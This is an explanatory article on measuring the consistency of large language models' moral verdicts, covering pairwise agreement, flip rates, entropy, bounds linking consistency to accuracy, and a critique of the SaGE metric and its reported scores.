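# How the consistency of AI moral judgments relates to accuracy, human agreement and model capability

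## What do consistency, accuracy, human agreement and capability each measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution. People ask them for moral advice, and researchers test them on moral dilemmas, but their verdicts often change. A model may call an act wrong, then call it acceptable when someone rephrases the question or sends it again. Moral consistency measures how often a model gives the same moral verdict when only the wording or the random sample changes.

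Researchers turned to consistency mostly because measuring it requires no reference answers. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, start from the observation that many moral scenarios have no universally agreed answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment. Comparing a model's answers with each other avoids this problem, and it is cheap because nobody has to label anything. But a consistent verdict may still be a bad one. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in their review *Consistency in Language Models*, note that a model can be internally consistent and factually incorrect. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures consistency and validity separately. It tests consistency by whether verdicts flip when the order of presentation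 is reversed, and validity by whether they match a reference answer or avoid simply siding with the narrator.

So it matters whether consistency goes along with anything else a supervisor would want: accuracy, agreement with people, or general capability.

### One question in three wordings

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on hypothetical scenarios. Each question was asked using three templates, with the two options in both orders. In one scenario, you are playing cards and could deal yourself better ones from the bottom of the deck. Human annotators preferred dealing fairly, but at least seven of the models strongly preferred cheating.

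Take that scenario and ask it in three ways: "Choose A or B", "Repeat the action you prefer", and "Do you prefer the first action to the second?" Suppose a model's replies amount to *fair*, *fair*, *cheat*. Suppose also that 80 people out of 100 would deal fairly. (The replies and the 80 are invented.)

The three replies form three pairs, and only one pair matches, so consistency is 1/3. Two of the three replies match the human label, so accuracy is 2/3. Agreement with the human majority is also 2/3, because the label here is the majority verdict. A researcher could instead compare the spread of the model's replies with the spread of human opinion. Fair dealing accounts for 67% of the model's replies and 80% of people's choices, a gap of 13 percentage points.

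Other sets of replies to the same question give quite different results:

| Replies | Consistency (matching pairs) | Accuracy | Gap to the human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair, fair, cheat | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| fair, fair, fair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| cheat, cheat, cheat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The last row is the consistent-but-wrong case. The first row is odder: the least consistent model comes closest to the human spread.

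### Consistency

A consistency score can measure whether a model gives the same verdict across rewordings that keep the meaning (paraphrase consistency) or across repeated runs of the identical prompt (resampling consistency). Resampling consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature may inflate inconsistency by making the model use words it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. Scherrer and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and van Nuenen and Sachdeva at 0.4, so their raw numbers are not directly comparable.

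A model can have one kind of consistency without the other. In the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, three older OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) answered with high certainty under any one question form but changed their answers when the form changed. Google's flan-t5-small was unsure under every form, to a similar degree.

Three formulas cover most of the literature.

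**Pairwise agreement** is the share of pairs of verdicts that match. For verdicts $v_1,\dots,v_n$ to the same question,

$$A=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[v_i=v_j],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two verdicts are the same and 0 otherwise. Five verdicts make ten pairs. If four say "wrong" and one says "acceptable", six pairs match and $A=0.6$. That is a harsher number than the 80% who sided with the majority, and readers who compare papers should check which of the two they are looking at. (The version that Bonagiri and colleagues print sums over all $i\neq j$, which taken literally counts each pair twice.) For free-text answers the yes-or-no match gives way to a similarity score, and SaGE, short for Semantic Graph Entropy, is one such score.

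**Flip rate** is the share of verdicts that differ from a baseline after the prompt is altered. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, the baseline is the option the model chose in more than half of repeated runs on the unaltered prompt. If a model picks treatment in 9 of 10 plain runs and in 7 of 10 runs after a rewording, the flip rate is 0.1 for plain repetition and 0.3 for the rewording, so the rewording accounts for 0.2. Across the three frontier models in the study, flip rates were 3% for repetition and below 9% for paraphrases. They rose sharply in a control that reversed the ethical content of the case. Such a control helps detect models that ignore the content, since a model that answers "wrong" to everything would have a flip rate of zero.

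A flip rate and the noise subtracted from it need to be measured the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Surface edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. They conclude that this is within the "noise floor", which averaged 8.3%. But the noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs on identical text were not unanimous, and three runs have more chances to disagree than one edited run has to flip. With two possible verdicts, the rarer having probability $p$, three runs fail to be unanimous with probability $3p(1-p)$. A fresh run departs from the majority of those three with probability $p(1-p)[1+4p(1-p)]$, which is between a third and two thirds as large. Rescaling by that ratio lowers the floor to roughly 3% to 5.5%. This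 estimate is rough because the study used five verdict categories, but surface edits probably do cause some flips beyond noise. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case, with a flip rate of 7.3% against a rescaled floor of 1.3% to 2.6%.

**Normalised entropy** measures how spread out repeated verdicts are, from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (an even spread over every possible verdict):

$$NE=\frac{\sum_{k}p_k\log(1/p_k)}{\log K}.$$

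Here $p_k$ is the share of replies that give verdict $k$ (a verdict that never comes up adds nothing to the sum), and $K$ is the number of verdicts the model can choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used $K=5$ and 15 samples per dilemma. If 12 of the 15 replies blame the other party and 3 blame no one, the entropy is 0.31. The same split on a right-or-wrong question, with $K=2$, gives 0.72, so entropies from tests with different numbers of possible verdicts are not comparable either. Their four models had average entropies from 0.043 (GPT-4.1) to 0.157 (DeepSeek V3). For comparison, a dilemma on which 14 of the 15 replies agree has an entropy of 0.15.

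All of these scores also depend on which changes the researcher assumes leave the question the same. In the Reddit study, retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, more than three times the rate for surface edits, although the conflict stayed the same. The scores are also imprecise when the sample is small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports paraphrase consistency of 0.90 to 1.00 in five model families, but it used only ten pairs of questions, so one changed answer lowers the score by 0.10 and the confidence interval is about ±0.20.

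### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a benchmark's answer key, which for moral questions usually comes from people.

The standard example is ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) to test whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday "commonsense" morality. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabelled them. The team kept justice, duties and short commonsense examples only if at least four of five relabellers agreed. The longer commonsense stories came from Reddit, and the team kept those with at least 100 votes, at least 95% of them for the same verdict. The team also left out ambiguous dilemmas and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. The writers and labellers were English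 speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When annotators in India relabelled the short commonsense test items, their majority verdict matched the ETHICS label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also drops examples on which its evaluators split.

"Accurate" on ETHICS therefore means agreeing with people on questions where people agree with one another. A model that scores well on accuracy will tend to score well on human agreement because the two scores largely measure the same thing. MORABLES, the benchmark used in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, instead takes its answer key from the morals of 709 classical fables.

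Consistency is most attractive as a measure where no answer key exists, but checking it against accuracy requires one. Answer keys like the one in ETHICS exist only for questions on which people largely agreed.

For justice, duties and virtues, ETHICS gives credit only if a model classifies a whole group of related examples correctly. Justice examples come in groups of four, so random guessing scores 6.3% (0.5⁴), and a model that independently got each example right 80% of the time would score 41% (0.8⁴). This rule penalizes erratic answers in a way that ordinary accuracy does not, but it doesn't test paraphrase consistency, because the grouped examples differ in meaning and often in the right answer.

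### Human agreement

Human agreement more commonly means matching the majority verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people relabel each of 500 items from ETHICS, then compared seven models with the majority label. They explicitly treat that label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched it on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Agreement among the human labellers was 88.1%, but that figure compares labellers with one another, so it doesn't show that the models match the majority as often as people do. When labellers split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one person is outside the majority. A typical labeller therefore matched the majority about 94% of the time, helped by having a vote in it.

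Measuring agreement on verdicts also leaves out the reasons for them. Machidon and colleagues compared the moral principles that people and models ticked to support their commonsense verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 between one person and another.

The other version compares spreads of opinion. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments on it, and computed

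$$\Delta=\left|P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable})-P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\right|.$$

A smaller gap between a model's answers and the spread of human opinion is better, and the best single models averaged 0.25. Suppose 55% of people find an act acceptable. A model that always answers "acceptable" matches the majority perfectly but still has a gap of 0.45. A perfectly consistent model can never bring the gap below the size of the human minority, so on contested questions consistency conflicts with matching the spread of opinion. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) documents this pattern in dilemmas about allocating organs, where models tend to settle on one recommendation even when human disagreement persists. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. It would be odd for an adviser to give every ninth caller a different answer because one person in nine disagrees.

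### Capability

Nobody measures general ability directly, so researchers use stand-ins.

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, is the oldest measure of capability. Developers often keep it secret. Scherrer and colleagues had to list GPT-4 and the Claude models as "unknown" and relied on outside estimates for several others. Parameter count also doesn't reflect how a model was trained. In the original ETHICS experiments, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and only a few worked examples in its prompt, averaged 39.3% on the normal test set, while ALBERT-xxlarge, a much smaller model trained on the task, reached 71.0%. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two models built on the same base as Mistral-7B-Instruct flipped more often than it did, a difference that parameter count cannot explain.

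Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, come closer to what people mean by ability. But they miss whatever the exam leaves out, they stop separating models once most score near the top, and a model may have seen the questions in training. A combined index merges many benchmarks into one number, which makes it less sensitive to the quirks of any single test. The result still depends on which tests are included, and an average can hide uneven performance. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, for example, Gemma 12B matched the human majority on 91% of commonsense items but only about half of the utilitarian ones.

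### Comparing models and comparing questions

Consistency can be compared with accuracy at two levels. A model-level comparison shows whether more consistent models are also more accurate, which helps someone choosing between models. For someone who already has a model, a question-level comparison shows whether the answers it gives consistently are more accurate than its other answers. The two comparisons can give different results. In this invented example, three models each answer 100 questions, and a question counts as steady if the model gives the same verdict for every rewording.

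| Model | Steady questions | Accuracy on steady questions | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| B | 70 | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| C | 50 | 96% | 64% | 80% |

The more consistent models in the table are less accurate, but each model's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones, by 20 points or more. It would therefore be a mistake to pick the most consistent model here, but sensible to trust a model's consistent answers over its inconsistent ones.

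Researchers usually summarise such relations with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's version, for paired values $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 (the points fall on a descending line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the points fall on an ascending line). Across the three invented models, consistency and overall accuracy correlate at −0.99. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values.

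A correlation coefficient describes how tightly points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Across the four models in the Reddit study, average entropy and the flip rate under surface edits correlate at 0.96, yet entropy varies almost fourfold while the flip rate only ranges from 7.1% to 8.2%. Four points are also very few, and the coefficient becomes −0.53 when surface edits are replaced with persuasive additions to the story. With large samples, a correlation can be statistically detectable but far too small to matter. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* found such a correlation, 0.046, between how heavily a case was paraphrased and how often the decision flipped.

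Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that, within each model, verdicts on dilemmas with higher entropy flipped more often when the dilemmas were altered, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. Their abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. The lower figures are safer because that analysis computed entropy and the baseline verdict from separate runs, so one unusual sample could not raise both entropy and the flip rate.

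Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy may reflect a confounder, a third factor that affects both. Across questions, the likely confounder is human consensus. When nearly everyone agrees on a question, a model is likely to answer it both consistently and correctly, so consistency could predict accuracy only because it identifies easy questions. Across models, the candidates are capability and fine-tuning, the extra training that developers apply before release. A model with more of either may follow instructions better, which could make its answers vary less between question formats and also raise its benchmark scores. Researchers can control for these factors by comparing questions with similar human consensus, or models with similar capability and training, and checking how much of the correlation remains.

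## How tightly does consistency constrain accuracy?

Part of the relation between consistency and accuracy is arithmetic and can be worked out before testing a model. If a question has one right answer, two right replies always match, but two wrong replies may match too. So an accurate model has to be fairly consistent, though a model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistakes.

### Deriving consistency from accuracy

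Take questions with two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", one of which is the answer in the key. For any one question, let $p$ be the chance that the model gives the keyed answer when someone picks a wording at random and runs the model once. Assume that replies to different wordings of the same question are independent, like separate tosses of one biased coin. Two replies match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

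$$p^2+(1-p)^2=1-2p(1-p).$$

Questions with $p=0.9$ and $p=0.1$ both give 0.82. Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the result, because the formula depends only on how lopsided the replies are, not on which verdict they favour.

Now average over all the questions. The average of $p$ is the model's accuracy $a$, and the average of $p^2$ is $a^2+\mathrm{Var}(p)$, where the variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p$ differs from question to question. Expected pairwise consistency is therefore

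$$C=1-2a(1-a)+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

In vision research, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used the part without the variance as the agreement expected by chance between two independent observers of equal accuracy. The variance term adds the agreement that comes from being reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of right-or-wrong scores, $a(1-a)$, into variance between questions and "prediction variance", the noise from asking the same question again. Consistency is 1 minus twice the prediction variance, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is still perfectly consistent.

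### What each score rules out

The variance is zero if $p$ is the same for every question. It reaches its maximum, $a(1-a)$, if every $p$ is either 0 or 1. Hence

$$1-2a(1-a)\;\le\;C\;\le\;1.$$

An accuracy of 0.99 forces consistency of at least 0.98. An accuracy of 0.9 forces at least 0.82, and 0.6 forces only 0.52, barely above the 0.50 of a coin-flipper. Solving the same inequality for accuracy gives the range that each consistency score leaves open:

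| Consistency | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

High accuracy guarantees high consistency, but a highly consistent model can still be very inaccurate. A supervisor can therefore learn more about accuracy from a low consistency score than from a high one. A score of 0.52 means that the model is close to guessing, while a supervisor who measures 1.00 learns nothing about its accuracy.

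Consistency caps only the accuracy of single replies. A model that matches the answer key 60% of the time on every question has a consistency of 0.52, but the majority answer among 101 independent replies would match the key about 98% of the time.

A model that answers "wrong" to everything is the extreme case of uninformative consistency. Its consistency is 1, and its accuracy is whatever share of the items the benchmark happens to label "wrong": 0.5 on a balanced benchmark, 0.9 on one where nine items in ten describe misdeeds. (How often real models are steadily wrong is a matter for measurement, as in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026).)

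Changing the temperature gives a less artificial example. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines a true-or-false test on which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Accuracy is 0.5 and, by the formula above, consistency is 0.67. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every $p$ becomes 0 or 1, which raises consistency to 1.00 but leaves accuracy at 0.5. In Miller's other example, $p$ runs from 1/3 to 1, and the same change raises accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75. If $p$ instead runs from 0 to 2/3, accuracy falls from 0.33 to 0.25. In both of these cases, consistency rises from 0.63 to 1.00.

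A model's accuracy $a$ would equal its consistency $C$ if the model were also calibrated, meaning that among all the verdicts it gives with probability $q$, a share $q$ match the answer key. The key then behaves like one more reply from the model, so a reply matches the key as often as it matches another reply to the same question. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* and found that image classifiers come close to it. In one experiment, networks with different starting weights and different training data misclassified 33.6% of images on average and disagreed with one another on 34.8%.

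However, checking calibration on new questions requires an answer key, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. Language models can be far from calibrated. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed repeated answers to GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. On average, 89% of gpt-4.1's replies to a question matched its most common answer, but that answer was right only 48% of the time.

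### Why the correlation between models can take either sign

Plotted against accuracy, the lower bound $1-2a(1-a)$ is a U. It stands at 1 when accuracy is 0, falls to 0.5 when accuracy is 0.5, and climbs back to 1. If models sat exactly on this curve, the correlation between consistency and accuracy would depend entirely on which stretch of it a study happened to sample:

| Accuracies of the models | Their consistency | Correlation |
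|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.52, 0.58, 0.68, 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.58, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.82, 0.68, 0.58, 0.52 | −0.98 |

In the middle row, accuracy completely determines consistency, but the correlation is zero because Pearson's coefficient measures only linear relationships. A model can score below one half on two-option questions if they are designed to mislead it, or if it favours a verdict that is rarely correct according to the answer key. The U-shaped relationship may also help explain why *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a negative correlation among smaller models and a positive one among larger models.

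Real models sit above the curve, since they find some questions easier than others. Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance agreement that Geirhos and colleagues used, expresses how far above. Applied to one model's repeated replies, it is the variance as a share of its maximum:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{a(1-a)},\qquad C=1-2a(1-a)(1-\kappa).$$

If all the models share the same kappa, the U keeps its shape but gets shallower. With $\kappa=0.8$, its lowest point is 0.90 instead of 0.50, and the correlations in the table stay the same. If kappa differs between models, the differences can hide the U completely. A model with accuracy 0.6 and a kappa of 1 is perfectly consistent, while a model with accuracy 0.9 and a kappa of 0 has a consistency of only 0.82. So a study of models with accuracies above one half will tend to find a positive correlation for purely arithmetical reasons, unless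 the less accurate models have higher kappas.

Near the ceiling there is little left to correlate. Two observers who answer independently with 95% accuracy already agree on 90.5% of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, so any models more accurate than that must all have consistency scores between 0.905 and 1. This is a case of range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only part of a variable's range. *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* traces the observation back to Karl Pearson. If the full range of models gives a correlation $r$, and a study's models spread only a fraction $u$ as widely around the same straight line, the expected correlation is

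$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

With $r=0.8$ and $u=0.25$, it drops to 0.32. The same thing can happen across questions. In Ding's data, the correlation between agreement and correctness on GPQA was 0.20 for gpt-4.1 and 0.35 for the less consistent gpt-4.1-mini on the same questions. Ding attributes this to gpt-4.1's agreement clustering at the maximum.

Correcting for chance doesn't make the comparison reliable when accuracy is very high. At an accuracy of 0.99, a change of 0.005 in consistency changes kappa, the chance-corrected measure, by 0.25. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined at perfect accuracy because there are no errors to compare.

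### The parallel with psychological tests

Psychologists have a long-standing version of this problem. A test is reliable if it gives similar scores when someone takes it again, and valid if the scores mean what they are supposed to mean. Unreliable scores weaken every correlation they enter. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which is due to Charles Spearman:

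$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}.$$

Here $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation they would have without measurement error. Because $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, a test with reliability 0.40 cannot correlate above $\sqrt{0.40}\approx0.63$ with even a perfectly measured outcome. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) uses this example in a review of psychological research on language models.

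The bound on accuracy restates the limit that reliability places on correlation. Suppose the model and the answer key each say "wrong" half the time. The reliability of the model's verdicts is then $2C-1$, where $C$ is consistency, and their correlation with the key is $2a-1$, where $a$ is accuracy. If consistency is 0.70, reliability is 0.40. The correlation can then be at most the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63, which limits accuracy to about 0.82. The same reliability also allows a correlation of −0.63, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.18.

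Spearman's formula does not require $r_{\text{true}}$ to be large. Lin attributes reliable but invalid scores to systematic bias. A slant in the training data shifts answers the same way every time, so retesting never exposes it. Tests of language models do seem to produce such scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and found that most models answered about as consistently as people do. But across models, questionnaire scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with behaviour on related tasks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar problem with a questionnaire built from the behaviour of language models rather than designed for humans. The questionnaire was reliable, but four of its five scales predicted neither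 human ratings of the models' behaviour nor objective measures of it.

Spearman's formula also implies that when a study measures moral consistency with a small test, a weak correlation with accuracy may partly reflect measurement error.

### What breaks the derivation

The derivation treats wordings as interchangeable draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the requirements for this, which include keeping the task and answer format the same in every variant. The three question templates in the survey by Scherrer and colleagues would not qualify, because they change the answer format. If a model always gives the keyed answer under one template and never under another, accuracy is 0.5 and consistency between the two is 0, below the supposed minimum of 0.5. Dependence between answers can also raise consistency. Lin points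 out that when a model answers several questions in one conversation, its earlier replies become part of the prompt and encourage it to stay in line with them.

A weaker bound survives all of this. Two replies can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is at most twice the error rate, and

$$C\ge 2a-1.$$

Without independence, an accuracy of 0.99 still guarantees a consistency of at least 0.98. For an accuracy of 0.9, the minimum falls from 0.82 to 0.80, and for 0.6 it falls from 0.52 to 0.20. Independence therefore hardly affects the guarantee for very accurate models but matters much more for mediocre ones. The card-game replies *fair*, *fair*, *cheat* have an accuracy of 2/3 and a consistency of 1/3, which is exactly the minimum without independence.

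**More than two options.** Wrong replies can now disagree with each other. If they spread evenly over the wrong options, the lower bound with $K$ options becomes

$$C\ge a^2+\frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}.$$

With four options, the curve starts at 0.33 for a model that is never right, dips to 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.25, and then rises to 1. Because it falls so little before rising, consistency should be a better sign of accuracy than with two options. This fits Ding's audit, where agreement predicted correctness better in all six conditions on AIME, a mathematics competition with answers from 0 to 999 (correlations of 0.31 to 0.59), than on four-option GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). To compare tests with different numbers of options, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales each test's agreement score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

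But wrong replies often cluster on the same answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the GPT-4.1 runs from Ding's data in which the most common answer was wrong. Simulations that spread the wrong replies evenly reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement in those runs. Simulations that made certain wrong answers more likely for each question reproduced 81% to 93% of it on GPQA. If every wrong reply lands on the same option, a four-option question behaves like a two-option one, and the left arm of the U returns.

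When replies are free text, someone has to decide when two of them count as the same. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts five generated formulas into groups of equivalent ones and counts the pairs that fall in the same group. Moral advice has no comparable test of equivalence. With a similarity score such as SaGE, two replies that reach the right verdict for different reasons can score well below 1. Even the weaker bound then fails, because a model could be right every time and still look inconsistent.

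## What did the study that called consistency and accuracy independent show?

The claim that consistency and accuracy are unrelated comes from Bonagiri and colleagues' abstract for *SaGE*, which calls them "independent problems". Most of the paper is about how much a model's moral advice changes when someone rewords the question. It compares consistency with accuracy in one short experiment near the end, using nine models and two benchmarks that don't test ethics.

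### From written answers to a score

Bonagiri and colleagues wanted to score ordinary written answers, not one-word verdicts. They sampled 10,000 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of 38,000 exchanges in which people put moral prompts to chatbots, and processed each question in five steps:

1. Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot model, wrote five paraphrases. The team kept only those that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic measure that rewards saying the same thing in different words.
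2. Each of 11 models answered every paraphrase.
3. Vicuna read each question and answer and wrote down the "rule of thumb" behind the answer, a short general judgment such as that you should give money to the poor.
4. A DeBERTa model trained to compare sentences turned each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
5. The SaGE formula compared the embeddings for the same question.

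The resulting dataset is the Moral Consistency Corpus. The team published it as *MCC* (2024), with 50,000 questions, the models' answers and the rules.

The third step is included because two answers can apply the same principle in very different words. But the rules are Vicuna's summaries, so they don't show what led a model to its answer, and they can change the answer's meaning. In one worked example in the prompt, the answer is that fighting a losing battle is never worth it, and the rule derived from it is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", which is arguably a different claim. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that rule generation can be inconsistent, so some of the inconsistency that SaGE measures may come from Vicuna rather than the model being tested.

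### The formula

Let $d_{ij}$ be the cosine distance between two embeddings: 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Let $D$ be the average distance over all pairs of the $n$ texts, and let $p_i$ be text $i$'s share of the total distance. Then

$$\text{SaGE}=1-D\cdot\frac{\sum_i p_i\log(1/p_i)}{\log n},\qquad p_i=\frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j d_{ij}}.$$

Identical texts score 1 (their average distance is 0) and completely unrelated texts score 0.

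The formula in the published paper differs from the version above, and it can't be what the team computed. It uses cosine similarity instead of distance and omits the minus sign that entropy needs. As written, it gives five identical answers a score of 2.25 and five unrelated ones 1.25, but the reported scores all lie between 0 and 1. Restoring only the minus sign gives −0.25 for identical answers and 0.75 for unrelated ones, so a more consistent model would score lower. The score behaves as described only if the formula also uses distance. An early version of the work, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), defines the score with cosine distance, and the conference slides by Bonagiri and colleagues also describe the graph that way.

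The entropy part of SaGE makes little difference to the score. If all the texts are equally far apart, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and SaGE equals the average cosine similarity. If four of five texts are identical and the fifth is unrelated to them, the average similarity is 0.60 and SaGE is 0.66. SaGE is therefore close to pairwise agreement with partial credit for similar wording.

SaGE doesn't count failures, and answers that never contradict one another can still score 0.68. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025), a master's thesis that includes the SaGE work, treats the top score of 0.681 as if it implied a failure rate, concluding that even the best models fail to reason consistently more than 30% of the time. A score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because even the question paraphrases scored only 0.860 when compared with one another in the early version.

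### Scores on the moral questions

The team computed SaGE both on the answers and on the rules inferred from them:

| Model | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| opt-125m | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| opt-1.3b | 0.263 | 0.268 |
| opt-2.7b | 0.277 | 0.284 |
| opt-6.7b | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| opt-13b | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 0.584 | 0.563 |
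| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |

(The numbers in most of the names are parameter counts, from 125 million to 13 billion.)

The often-quoted maximum of 0.681 is GPT-3.5 Turbo's score based on answers. Bonagiri and colleagues consider rules of thumb the better basis for scoring. On that basis, the highest score is 0.575, and both OpenAI models score lower than falcon-7b-instruct.

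Scores rise steadily with size among the five OPT models, which Meta released openly, and the larger Llama 2 model scores higher than the smaller one. Size doesn't explain every difference, since falcon-7b-instruct scores far above Llama-2-7b-chat with about as many parameters.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over GPT-4 looks like the most surprising result, but it is also the least reliable. The team ran these two models on only 10% of the corpus. More seriously, the early version of the paper reports the same two answer scores the other way round, with 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5, and the published version doesn't explain the switch. These scores are therefore not a sound basis for concluding whether stronger models are less consistent.

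The study checked SaGE against the judgments of three human raters, who decided whether pairs of answers to 500 questions calling for a moral opinion meant the same thing. The raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.868, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Across questions, SaGE's correlation with the human ratings was 0.561 when computed on answers and 0.592 on rules of thumb. The correlations for BERTScore, an older measure of similarity in meaning, were 0.522 and 0.527, and those for two measures of word overlap were lower.

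A correlation of 0.592 means that SaGE accounts for about 35% (0.592²) of the variation in the human ratings. SaGE is better than the alternatives but still a rough measure for any single question. Averaging over thousands of questions removes much of the random error but not systematic error, such as when a model scores high on every question because it phrases all its advice the same way.

The description of this check is also a bit unclear. According to the paper's text, the team converted the raters' yes-or-no labels into an entropy, but according to the caption and slides, they averaged them. The average makes more sense, because the entropy of yes-or-no labels is zero both when every pair matches and when no pair does.

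Using the same 500 questions, the team varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5. When they sent the identical question five times, the answers became less consistent as the temperature rose. When they sent five paraphrases, the score hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model that sampling settings can't fix. It is safer to conclude only that lowering the temperature makes answers to a repeated question more consistent but does little for consistency across paraphrases, as SaGE measures it.

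### Giving the model a rule to follow

The team also tried to make GPT-3.5 more consistent. They added a rule of thumb to each prompt, taken from those people had written for the Moral Integrity Corpus, and asked the model to keep it in mind while answering. On 500 handpicked questions, its SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548, which the paper reports as an improvement of around 10%, although the relative increase is 25%.

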